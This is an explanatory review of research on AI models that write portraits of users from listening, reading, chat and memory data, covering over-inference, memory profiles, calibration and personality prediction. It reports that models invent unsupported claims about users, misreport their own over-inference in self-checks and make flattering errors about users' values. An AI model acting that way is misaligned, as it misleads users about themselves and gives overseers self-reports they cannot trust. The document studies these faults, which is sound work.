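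DeepSeek's portrait describes a strong preference for electronic music, treats the Latin songs only as an influence on the person's pop, and omits the sleep music. The participant gave it a 4. Llama's portrait, which also got a 4, names Bad Bunny, Shakira and Daddy Yankee and includes "Dog Music" as a sign of interest in "calming and atmospheric soundscapes". Its other example is an instrumental cover of Calvin Harris's "Feel So Close", listed as electronic dance music. Gemini's portrait, which got a 7, gives Latin music its own sentence and suggests that the person uses some music "for relaxation or background ambiance".

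DeepSeek's portrait falls short on coverage and Llama's on fidelity, while Gemini's does fairly well on both. Gemini also described how the person uses music rather than what they like, which suits tracks that people play to fall asleep. That description could still be wrong about the person, since somebody may have played "Dog Music" eight times for a dog. The participant didn't explain the score of 7, so it may have had nothing to do with that sentence. In the study as a whole, Llama's portraits scored higher than Gemini's.

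Participants were mostly happy with their portraits, but their written complaints cover nearly every kind of inaccuracy. One found many track names that did not exist or were credited to the wrong artist, and noticed more of these errors in longer, more detailed descriptions. Another objected that a portrait described the electronic group Whomadewho as a rock band. A regular reggae listener found no mention of reggae and wondered whether the sample was too short. Someone else wasn't sure how to rate statements about artists' countries because they didn't know where all their artists came from. Self-recognition can't establish whether such statements are true.

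The most useful complaint came from a participant who said that about a fifth of the portraits had picked an outlier genre they didn't care about. The genre matched a single track or artist they had streamed a lot, such as the zouk song "4 Kampé", so the record supported those claims, but the participant still rejected them. They were also sad to see no Carioca funk or Afrobeat, which they love but rarely stream because they don't know how to find good tracks.

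The study has limits. Its participants all worked for one music company and probably know more about genres than most listeners. Newer models have since replaced all three that it tested, and its version of Llama, with about three billion parameters, was small even at the time. Current models probably invent fewer tracks, but they would still miss Carioca funk as a favourite genre, because the list doesn't contain any.

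### Whether a recognisable portrait is also a useful one

A good profile helps a recommender system choose the right items. Sguerra and colleagues checked whether the portraits that people rated highly also did this better. For each person, they mixed ten tracks the person had played, but that had not been used to create the portrait, with 1,000 tracks the person had not played. A program then ranked all the tracks by how closely they matched the portrait. Higher-rated portraits led to slightly better rankings when Gemini or Llama had written them, but not when DeepSeek had.

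Other factors affected the two measures differently. Longer listening windows generally improved the recommendations, except with Llama, but hardly changed the ratings. People with popular tastes got better recommendations but didn't rate their portraits higher. The researchers suggest companies could write one profile for the user to read and another for the software. That might improve both measures, but it would undermine the original reason for writing profiles in words, because users would be inspecting and correcting a text that doesn't control what they are offered.

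A recommender may score well even if it makes little use of the description. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most research finds that recommenders with text profiles are about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes better. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt the system of Ramos and colleagues and got similarly competitive scores. They then changed a profile from a love of romantic comedies to a love of crime thrillers. The predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films, and the share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28 to 30 per cent.

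In a harder test, the system had to pick out one film that a person had reviewed from among 99 that they had not. It did about as well as chance, and worse than a list of the most popular films. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to training the system to predict star ratings, not to its use of text. Still, the system might have scored nearly as well with a false profile as with a true one.

### Other user studies

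Podcast listeners judged their profiles much as Deezer's employees did. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 47 people profiles that GPT-4.1 had written from 90 days of their Spotify listening. Most agreed that the profile was a reasonable high-level summary, but they were more divided on whether it captured their deeper interests. Some missed their favourite hosts, and several thought the profile reflected recent listening at the expense of lasting tastes. The Deezer result on time windows may therefore not apply to podcasts, or may apply only to whether people broadly recognise themselves.

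In Meta's much larger review, Guo and colleagues report that 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests the system displayed and judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. That figure is high, but the interests were short labels such as "Painting", which are easier to accept than a paragraph about one's character. It also doesn't measure how many of the users' interests were missing from the display.

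In 41 per cent of rejections, users said they had viewed the content without any personal interest in it, and in another 29 per cent they said the interest had been temporary. As with reading for work and music for sleep, the activity was real but the conclusion about the person was wrong or out of date. The system also lets users add an interest that their history doesn't show, which is what the samba dancer needs.

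People may also want a description of themselves to include more than their tastes and habits. In *SPeCtrum*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models play 80 real people, using demographic answers, personality and values questionnaires, short essays about likes and daily routines, or all of these together. The participants judged how well each version reflected their view of themselves. The essays worked better than the demographic answers or the questionnaires alone, but the full combination worked best. In an earlier test on characters from popular television series, the essays alone had worked about as well as the full combination. Models' training data includes a great deal about those characters, so a convincing portrait of a famous person is weak evidence of how well a model can describe a stranger.

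An experiment on film choices most clearly separates self-recognition from truth. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked 449 people to make 20 choices between pairs of films. A program used the choices to estimate each person's taste on ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity. In one group of 151, participants could also approve or remove the program's inferences as they went along. They then compared two summaries of their taste, one that took this feedback into account and one that used only their choices.

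Participants clearly preferred the summary with feedback, by an average of 1.07 points on a six-point scale from strong preference for one summary to strong preference for the other. But the feedback did not help the program predict their choices. Its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower with feedback, a difference well within chance. A separate group could adjust the strength of each inference instead of only approving or removing it. Their feedback raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and this group also preferred the summary with feedback.

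So corrections can make a description truer, but people's preference for the corrected version doesn't show that it is truer. The participants had just approved many of the statements they were judging, which gave them a reason to recognise themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues also retuned the program before measuring its accuracy, so the summaries people saw came from a slightly different version. The question was which film someone would rather watch right now, which depends on mood as well as taste.

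## Claims that go beyond the data

A reader's approval of a portrait doesn't show whether its claims go beyond the data. To find out, someone has to compare each claim with the data.

*Over-inference* means making claims about a person that the data does not support, whether or not they are true. If a model sees 40 history books in a user's data and writes "You distrust authority", that is over-inference even if the user does distrust authority, because the model could have written the same sentence about a retired police chief with the same books.

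Over-inference differs from *hallucination*, the best-known fault of language models, which usually means a false or unfounded statement. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of chatbot memory systems, separates two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination, such as a claim that Camus published *The Outsider* in 1962, conflicts with facts about the world. A faithfulness hallucination, such as a claim that a reading list includes *The Plague* when it doesn't, departs from the text given to the model. Over-inference is closer to a faithfulness hallucination but harder to spot, because nothing on a reading list contradicts "You have always felt like an outsider".

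### Four kinds of claim about one person

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) sorts claims about a user into four classes. One of the paper's invented users, Alex Chen, has told a chatbot three things: Alex works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and loved it, and has a cat that knocked over a coffee this morning.

| Class | What the claim does | Example about Alex |
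| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | "You enjoy rock climbing." |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | "You probably live in or near Seattle." |
| Stereotype | Applies an association with a group to the individual | "Your apartment has a modern and functional design." |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | "You are looking to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure." |

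The paper illustrates the reasonable class with a different user, who might be a night owl because they were still watching anime at 4 a.m. The Seattle claim is therefore only a likely example of that class. Grounded and reasonable claims are acceptable, while the other two kinds count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims about the user

If a reply makes 20 claims about Alex, of which five are grounded, seven reasonable, two stereotypes and six fabricated, the rate is (2 + 6) ÷ 20, or 40 per cent.

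The boundary between a reasonable claim and a stereotype is debatable. Some people who work for Seattle startups live in other states, and a guess about a software engineer's apartment might be right more often than not. The classes depend on where a guess comes from, not on how likely it is to be true. That standard seems too strict for a shopping recommendation, where a guess based on group averages can be useful and a wrong one does little harm. It makes more sense for a portrait, which should describe Alex rather than the typical software engineer.

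### MirageBench

Sun and colleagues used these classes to build a test called MirageBench. It has 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. A third of the people fit common stereotypes, a third defy them and a third do neither. Twelve models received exactly three facts about each person, usually their job and one or two hobbies, and an instruction to be specific and personalised. Each model then carried out six tasks per person.

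A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims from the replies and classified them. The judge also saw the full profiles but was told to use them only to check whether claims were true. A correct guess with no support in the three facts still counted as over-inference.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Over-inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 57.8% |
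| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 27.0% |

Every model over-inferred in more than a third of its claims. The average rate was 41.6 per cent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest at 35.1 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 close behind at 35.4 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, highest at 48.7 per cent. The task affected the rate about twice as much as the model did. A model can use the facts to choose a gift, such as a chalk bag for a climber, but Alex never described the apartment. Letters of recommendation normally praise specific achievements, so the models invented some, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

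The question about stress is probably the closest to a request for a portrait, since it is directly about the user's inner life. About two in five claims in the replies lacked support.

The models made more unsupported claims about people who fit stereotypes than about people who defied them, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits scarves and deadlifts 500 pounds. The rates were 44.8 per cent and 37.0 per cent. The models never saw the full profiles, so the difference must come from the facts they were shown. Knitting and a 500-pound deadlift don't suggest any one familiar type of person, so a model may have fewer stock details to add.

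A human annotator classified 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference in 95 per cent of cases, and the judge was more lenient in 14 of the 20 disagreements. These results are reassuring, but there was only one annotator, and the judge belongs to the same family as one of the two best-scoring models.

The scoring rule is also strict. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary and the reply mentioned the user's plans for a weekend trip, both the judge and the annotator counted the mention as fabricated, because the three facts didn't include a trip. Most people would call it a fair inference from the request. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are upper bounds, so comparisons between tasks are more informative than the 41.6 per cent average.

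### What models do when asked to list or check their inferences

The same models did far better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three facts, mark each item as stated or inferred, and explain their reasoning. The judge found errors in 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the items, depending on the model. So the models seem able to tell what the facts support, but they don't keep to it when they write a dating profile or describe a home.

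The contrast may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The paper calls the low figures "incorrect" rates, and its judge recorded whether a claim was true separately from whether the facts supported it, so the two sets of percentages may measure slightly different things. A model can also end a list when it runs out of safe inferences, but it has to keep writing a letter until it reaches a normal length.

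One possible safeguard is to have a model check its own writing. Sun and colleagues showed each model its finished replies and asked it to sort its claims into the four classes. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0 per cent of its claims as over-inference, while the judge labelled 48.7 per cent. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58.2 per cent, compared with the judge's 43.1 per cent. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60, where −1 is a fully reversed order.

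That result is very uncertain because it rests on only twelve models, several of them from the same companies. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which just includes zero. Much of the pattern also comes from two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and without them the correlation shrinks to about −0.33. The data don't establish that models with clean self-reports are worse, but they give no reason to choose a model because its self-report is clean.

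Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies from a single model. When one reply had a high rate of over-inference and another had a low rate, the model's own check ranked them correctly 58 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was at least 74 per cent for nine of the 12 models. A company could use such checks to decide which portraits to rewrite, as long as it didn't treat the reported rates as accurate.

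### From three facts to 240 books

Asking a model to write a letter of recommendation from three facts is a severe test. Sun and colleagues chose three to give the models enough to start personalising but not enough to do it reliably. A model given a list of 240 books has far more to restate, and could fill several paragraphs with grounded claims about genres, periods and authors. The over-inference rate for such a portrait is probably lower than 41.6 per cent, although MirageBench doesn't test this.

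But the extra books are mainly evidence about reading. The last 200 titles add little to what the first 40 show about the reader's home, marriage or worries. If the user asks what kind of person they are, the model still has to go well beyond the list, and the results by task suggest that over-inference is most common with questions like this.

A long list also makes it easier to find apparent support for almost any claim. Suppose 2 per cent of the books people read deal with grief, and someone with no special interest in the subject picks 240 books. The chance that at least three deal with grief is about 86 per cent. With 15 books, it would be about 0.3 per cent. A model could therefore write "You keep returning to stories of loss", name three real titles from the longer list, and still be describing a coincidence. The titles make the claim look grounded, but to judge it, the reader needs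 to know how many such books an ordinary list of that length would contain.

The closest evidence on a collection of this size comes from email. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that turns a person's activity into short statements about them. Eighteen people ran it on their last 200 emails, then judged a sample of the statements and marked about 76 per cent as accurate. Similarly, participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated 77 per cent of the inferences from their ChatGPT histories as accurate.

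These figures measure whether participants recognised themselves in the descriptions, rather than whether the descriptions matched the record, so they aren't directly comparable with MirageBench. The kinds of error are still informative. The email system focused on one part of some participants' lives, such as their finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. One participant said the emails in that account were "not representative of my life". In the ChatGPT study, the software treated one person's single request as a habit.

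### What ChatGPT stores about people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied real memory profiles and reached a much more favourable result. Eighty regular ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe donated their histories, which contained 2,050 memory entries. The researchers describe 84 per cent of these as directly grounded in what users had said.

That percentage is the average share of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, which is weak evidence that the history supports the entry. One person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", but "User dislikes Nirvana" would have matched the message equally well. The history also included earlier memory entries, so a later copy of an unsupported entry could look grounded. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered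 it, the average overlap was 47 per cent.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, provided a better measure by rating how well the full history supported each entry. It judged that users had stated 77 per cent of the entries directly or in other words. Another 14 per cent were logical inferences, 5 per cent had weak support and 4 per cent had none. The Nirvana entry had weak support, since people sometimes ask for similar bands on behalf of someone else. Some ratings may be too low because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

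Two of the study's other findings are less alarming than they sound. GPT-4o labelled 52 per cent of the entries as psychological, but the label covers preferences and goals as well as emotions and beliefs. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire. "The user wants to change careers" would count as psychological even if the user had said so directly. A search for words such as "remember" and "save" also found that 96 per cent of the entries followed no explicit request to remember something. That matters for users' control over the profile, but an unrequested entry can still accurately record what someone said.

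About 9 per cent of ChatGPT's memory entries had little or no support, compared with about 42 per cent of the claims in MirageBench. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. A memory feature takes notes on what people have told it, often at length, and it doesn't have to record anything. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, only about one message in 11 led to an entry. The models in MirageBench had only three facts and had to describe the apartment.

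When a model writes a portrait from memory, it can over-infer even if its notes are mostly accurate, for example by turning "User likes Nirvana" into nostalgia for the 1990s. Some notes will also be wrong to begin with. The 65 participants who had any entries had about 32 each, so a rate of 9 per cent means roughly three doubtful entries per person.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* supports part of this picture with a larger sample of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Only 0.6 per cent of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them. About 65 per cent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as learning Mandarin or wanting short replies. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors. Each memory was also labelled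 as stated or inferred, but the post doesn't report those totals, so it doesn't show how well the users' own words supported the entries.

Both samples consist of separate notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations. Their rates may not apply to the June 2026 version of memory, which has more opportunities to combine notes into new claims when it revises its summary.

### Old inferences that stay in memory

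An unsupported claim in a memory profile can affect replies for months, whereas one in a single portrait disappears when the user closes the chat. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 models kept a profile of a user through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and the model removed only 0.4 per cent of them from one round to the next. In one case it inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described, in the seventh, visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

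The pilot involved only two invented users, and its instructions told the models not to remove an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it, so some growth was inevitable. The models still differed greatly under the same instructions, with GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-8B dropping most of their entries each round. But the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user had contradicted it.

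Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in software built specifically for memory. They tested six systems on long simulated conversations in which facts about the user changed. Five missed more than half of the updates they should have made, often because they hadn't stored the original fact. In one example, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system records "Dislikes parrots". The sixth system, MemOS, missed a little over a third of the updates. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops MemOS.

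Models find it even harder to keep up with a user's preferences when the user doesn't state that they have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversation for each of 360 users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. Models then chose the reply that best suited the user from five options. All 25 models chose the reply that matched the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong options, and the best model answered only 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points.

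The researchers made the questions difficult by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history. The test also rewards something close to over-inference. A new chief executive might want direct advice, but might equally miss having time for Socratic discussion. In a separate study for the same paper, 160 people rated some of their preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. Only 17.5 per cent of these experiences were followed by large changes in several of the related preferences, so keeping the old belief will often be correct. After a major change in someone's life, a careful system would mark the old belief as doubtful and ask the user about it.

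### Saying how sure the claim is

Confident wording can turn a fair guess into a misleading claim. "You read to escape" and "You may read to escape, though the list can't show why you chose these books" contain the same guess, but only the second makes clear that it is a guess.

A set of claims is *calibrated* if the stated confidence matches the share that are true. If a model marks 100 claims about readers as 70 per cent likely, about 70 should be true. One claim is not enough to test this, and neither is one portrait with 20 claims. A company would have to compare claims about many people with what those people are like. That is feasible for facts such as age or occupation. *Conf-Profile* (2025), a method for inferring such attributes, adjusts the model's raw confidence scores and can then withhold any claim below a chosen threshold, which makes the profile more accurate but less complete.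 It is much less clear what would count as the right answer for a claim such as "You distrust authority".

A calibrated claim about a person might resemble those in the email system, which gives each statement with the observations behind it, a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. If someone receives a wedding invitation, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a confidence of 1.0, while "User needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4. New evidence can raise or lower the score. A similar summary of the reading list might read: "You logged 14 books about revolutions between 2019 and 2021 and none since. You may have had an interest in political upheaval that has passed, or you may have been taking a course."

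The system's confidence scores seem to have been of little use for telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* reports a Brier score of 0.17. This is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. Since participants accepted 76 per cent of the statements, a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. The system's confidence was too low more often than too high, which is the safer error.

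*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found that for five of the six models it tested, higher stated confidence was either unrelated to being correct or associated with being wrong. The models were shown three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to a male aged 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 got 23 per cent right with an average stated confidence of 88 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 got 94 per cent right with a confidence of 67 per cent.

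The three texts don't show how often models misjudge people in general, because the writers' styles were unusual for their ages. The teenager wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. The texts do show that a model can be confident for a bad reason, such as treating formal writing as a sign of age. The explanations models gave after Lee revealed the true ages weren't much help either. The least accurate model mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114.

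A percentage beside each claim could make a portrait more misleading. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average.

Models can often recognise when they should be less sure, but they seldom write less confidently as a result. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on simulated conversations in which a user's preference was settled, uncertain or revised. In one example, a user who prefers savoury food later mentions exploring local bakeries. The assistant could act on the old preference, ask about it, or offer both kinds of food. When a preference was uncertain, people chose the reply that simply acted on it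 in only 8.5 per cent of cases.

In the uncertain cases, the models picked a suitable reply 82 per cent of the time when given four options. Two of the four were suitable, so random choice would score 50 per cent, and the 82 per cent figure somewhat overstates the models' ability. When they wrote their own replies, only 37 per cent took a suitable approach, compared with 83 per cent when the preference was settled. The scoring of written replies was strict and counted only the main approach, so a reply that acted on the old preference and ended with a question could fail. Even so, when the researchers told the models which approach to take, they followed it 95 per cent of the time, which suggests that they could hedge or ask but often did not choose to.

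Dey and colleagues tried to fix this with prompts that explained the approaches, gave examples or asked the models to reason about how certain the preference was, but none consistently helped. Training the models further towards the approaches people preferred worked better, narrowing the gap in acceptable replies by about a third for unfamiliar users and conversation styles.

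## What taste can reveal about character

Some people who own 40 history books distrust authority. A model could estimate how likely this is, and hedge accordingly, if it had data on how closely people's reading correlates with their character. Psychologists have measured links between taste and personality for more than twenty years, mostly using music, and their results suggest roughly how accurate even a careful portrait can be.

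The argument for inferring character from a collection has three premises:

1. People's choices express lasting traits.
2. The collection records those choices.
3. The model knows which choices go with which traits.

All three are partly true. But choices also depend on mood, friends' recommendations and what the library had available. A collection includes things its owner didn't choose for themselves, such as the bedtime fantasy novels, and leaves out choices nobody logged. The model's knowledge of readers and listeners comes from careful research but also from many jokes, for example about people who own Russian novels. When a model applies such knowledge to one person, it can make stereotype claims like those in MirageBench.

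Even accurate knowledge about a genre's fans can be too coarse. Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann (2023), in *You don't know a person('s taste)*, surveyed 2,086 Germans and focused on the 1,749 who liked classical music, electronic dance music, metal, pop or rock. Within each genre they found four to six groups of fans. Some groups differed in how much they liked the genre as a whole, while others preferred its mainstream or its harder and more sophisticated side. Personality was related to these groups as well as to the genres, so a model given only "metal, 40 per cent" lacks some evidence that a full list of titles might preserve.

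### The evidence from music

Most of this research uses the *Big Five*, a standard model of personality with five traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). People answer a questionnaire about themselves and get a score on each trait. Researchers then calculate the correlation, *r*, between those scores and some measure of taste. The value of *r* is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

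*Musical Preferences Predict Personality* (Nave, Minxha and colleagues, 2018) reports two large tests. In one, 17,904 people rated 25 short excerpts of music they probably hadn't heard before. The other used the artists that 21,929 Facebook users had "liked", with at least 20 artists per person. In both tests, a program learned the links between musical taste and personality from nine-tenths of the people and predicted the personality scores of the remaining tenth, so it couldn't do well by memorising individuals.

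| Trait | *r* from 25 excerpts | *r* from liked artists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The predictions from liked artists were about as accurate as a co-worker's judgement for openness and neuroticism, and 55 to 77 per cent as accurate for the other traits. The neuroticism result is less impressive because age and gender alone predicted that trait about equally well. Facebook likes are also public, so someone who wants to appear adventurous may like adventurous artists and give adventurous answers to the questionnaire. That would raise the correlation without revealing much about how they live.

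The evidence from private listening is more mixed. For *Smartphone Sensing for the Ecologically Valid Assessment of Individual Differences*, Sust (2024) analysed what 330 people played on their phones over periods of 3 to 85 days. The analysis used 844 measures of the songs' sound, their lyrics and the person's listening habits, and predicted only openness significantly better than chance. In a second study, 110 people reported their moods during 1,631 listening sessions. Personality and mood together explained very little of how positive or energetic the chosen songs were. The only reliable effect was that people who felt more activated played more energetic music.

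*Just the Way You Are* (Anderson, Gil and colleagues, 2021) reports that listening predicted the Big Five personality traits with "moderate to high accuracy" among 5,808 Spotify users, who played 17.6 million songs in three months. The paper contrasts this with a review by Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017), *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, which suggested that personality plays only a small role. That review combined earlier studies, most of them based on what people said they liked. *Associations Between Musical Preferences and Personality* adds that the correlations in the review, which covered nearly 30 studies, were inconsistent.

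The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.3 "moderate", and *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* puts the usual results below that. It lists blues, jazz, classical and folk as the genres that open people tend to prefer. Sust's analysis also covered far fewer people than Anderson's. A correlation of 0.3 therefore seems reasonable for predicting openness from a good record of someone's music, but too high for the other four traits.

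It's uncertain how well this carries over to books, which seem to have been studied much less at this scale. A novel takes hours longer than a song, so people may choose each book more deliberately. But 240 books is a small sample compared with the about 3,000 plays per person that Anderson and colleagues had, and teachers, employers and relatives probably choose more of people's books than of their songs.

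### What a correlation of 0.3 allows a model to claim

A correlation of 0.3 means that the liked artists account for 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the differences between people in openness. The rest comes from other sources, including errors in the questionnaire.

It may be easier to think about a single listener. Suppose a program's predictions put someone in the more open half of the population. If predictions and scores both roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the questionnaire puts them in the same half is:

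1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 0.60

Of 100 people whom the program places in the more open half, about 60 belong there, compared with 50 if the placements were random. For agreeableness, where the correlation is 0.17, the number is about 55. If the five traits were independent, a portrait that used liked artists to place someone above or below the median on each would get all five right about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for random guesses.

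"You are a deeply open person" implies much more than that someone is above the median. Suppose it means that they are among the most open tenth of people. Someone whose predicted openness is above the median has about a 14 per cent chance of being in that group, compared with 10 per cent for a random person. Even a listener whose predicted openness is higher than that of 98 per cent of people has only about a 24 per cent chance. The evidence would support a sentence such as "People with your taste score a little higher on openness on average, though many don't."

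Weak links between taste and personality can still be useful to someone who makes many decisions at once. If a theatre advertises an experimental play to a million people with above-median predicted openness, about 600,000 of them really are above the median, compared with 500,000 in a random million. The other 400,000 ignore the advertisement, but if a model tells the same million people that they are more open than most, those 400,000 receive a false description of themselves.

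Nave and colleagues' comparison with co-workers is good evidence that these inferences are better than astrology. But it's a modest standard, because few people would treat a co-worker's impression of someone's openness as a finding about that person's character.

### Language models and people's own words

The programs in the music studies learned from thousands of people with known personality scores. A language model writing a portrait usually has no such scores and relies on general knowledge. Most tests of this approach use people's own writing, which can reveal much more than a list of titles.

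*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes two earlier tests. Peters and Matz gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without any examples to learn from. The models' estimates correlated with self-reported traits at 0.29 to 0.33, and openness and extraversion were the easiest to predict. Using ChatGPT-4, Piastra and Catellani got correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, but the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. So models working from posts did about as well as Nave's program did when predicting openness from the artists people liked.

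*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites more promising work in which GPT-4 predicted people's answers to personality questions from text, and the resulting scores agreed strongly with those from people's own answers. However, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) warns that evaluations have relied largely on synthetic or crowd-labelled data, which may not resemble what people say in ordinary conversation.

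Lee and colleagues, who had models play 80 real people, also tested whether GPT-4o could fill in those people's questionnaires from their short essays alone. Its answers had an average correlation with the people's own of 0.62 for personality and 0.36 for values. For television characters the averages were 0.69 and 0.71, so the correlations for real people were lower mainly for values.

The 0.62 isn't comparable with the 0.3 from the music studies if, as seems likely, the researchers calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them. Such a correlation measures how well the model ranked one person's traits relative to each other. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model could return the same typical profile for everyone and still get a positive result. The music studies measured how well a program could tell which people were more open than others,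 a skill needed to write a portrait specific to its subject.

### A month of chats and 19 values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested what a model could infer from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, chatted for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values in the instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about rodeos, taxes, burnout and what to have for dinner.

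They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values with three questions each. Each question describes someone to whom something matters, such as being wealthy or caring for nature, and participants rate the description from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered the same 57 questions on each participant's behalf, using only the chats, and gave its reasons.

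The model exactly matched the participant's answer 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. A random rating would come within one point 33 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the answers. Across the values, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

The results for individual values, measured with *weighted kappa*, are more revealing. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each rating.

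| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for people close to you | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Protecting one's public image | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For freedom of thought, the model's ratings were within a point of the participants' own three-quarters of the time, but it showed almost no ability to tell the participants apart, probably because both they and the model nearly always rated this value highly. A portrait that included "You value thinking for yourself" would have been right about most of them but uninformative about any individual. The average kappa over all 19 values is about 0.25. These are rough figures from a small group, and the percentages seem to come from 63 answers per value,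 although 20 people answering three questions would give only 60.

The model inferred that one participant cared about national stability, based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. It gave him a 5 out of 6, which matched his own answer, though he had never discussed the subject. Another participant also rated national security at 5, but the model gave him a 2 because the topic hadn't come up. After reading this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. A third participant rated being wealthy at 5. The model gave him a 2 and mentioned that he had eaten a cheap but good kebab, reasoning he called "super forced".

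The participants also read answers that a model wrote in their name and rated how much each was like them on the same six-point scale. They did not know how the model had produced each answer. On questions they had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. Answers based on random values averaged 3.70, and deliberately opposite ones averaged 2.27. Using the chats therefore raised ratings by only about one point over random values, and some of that gain may reflect style, because participants judged tone and opinion together.

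When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their questionnaire to the one the model had inferred. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A fluent explanation can strengthen that belief even when the explanation is wrong.

### Whether the errors flatter

The model tended to overestimate self-direction, which covers independent thought and action, and to underestimate tradition and power. Many students in their twenties would find these mistakes flattering, since they make the students seem more independent and less interested in status than they say they are. Yun and colleagues suspect that the model's training data is skewed towards openness to change. People may also talk about their own plans more often than about religion or family customs, and the model sometimes treated silence on a subject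 as a lack of interest in it.

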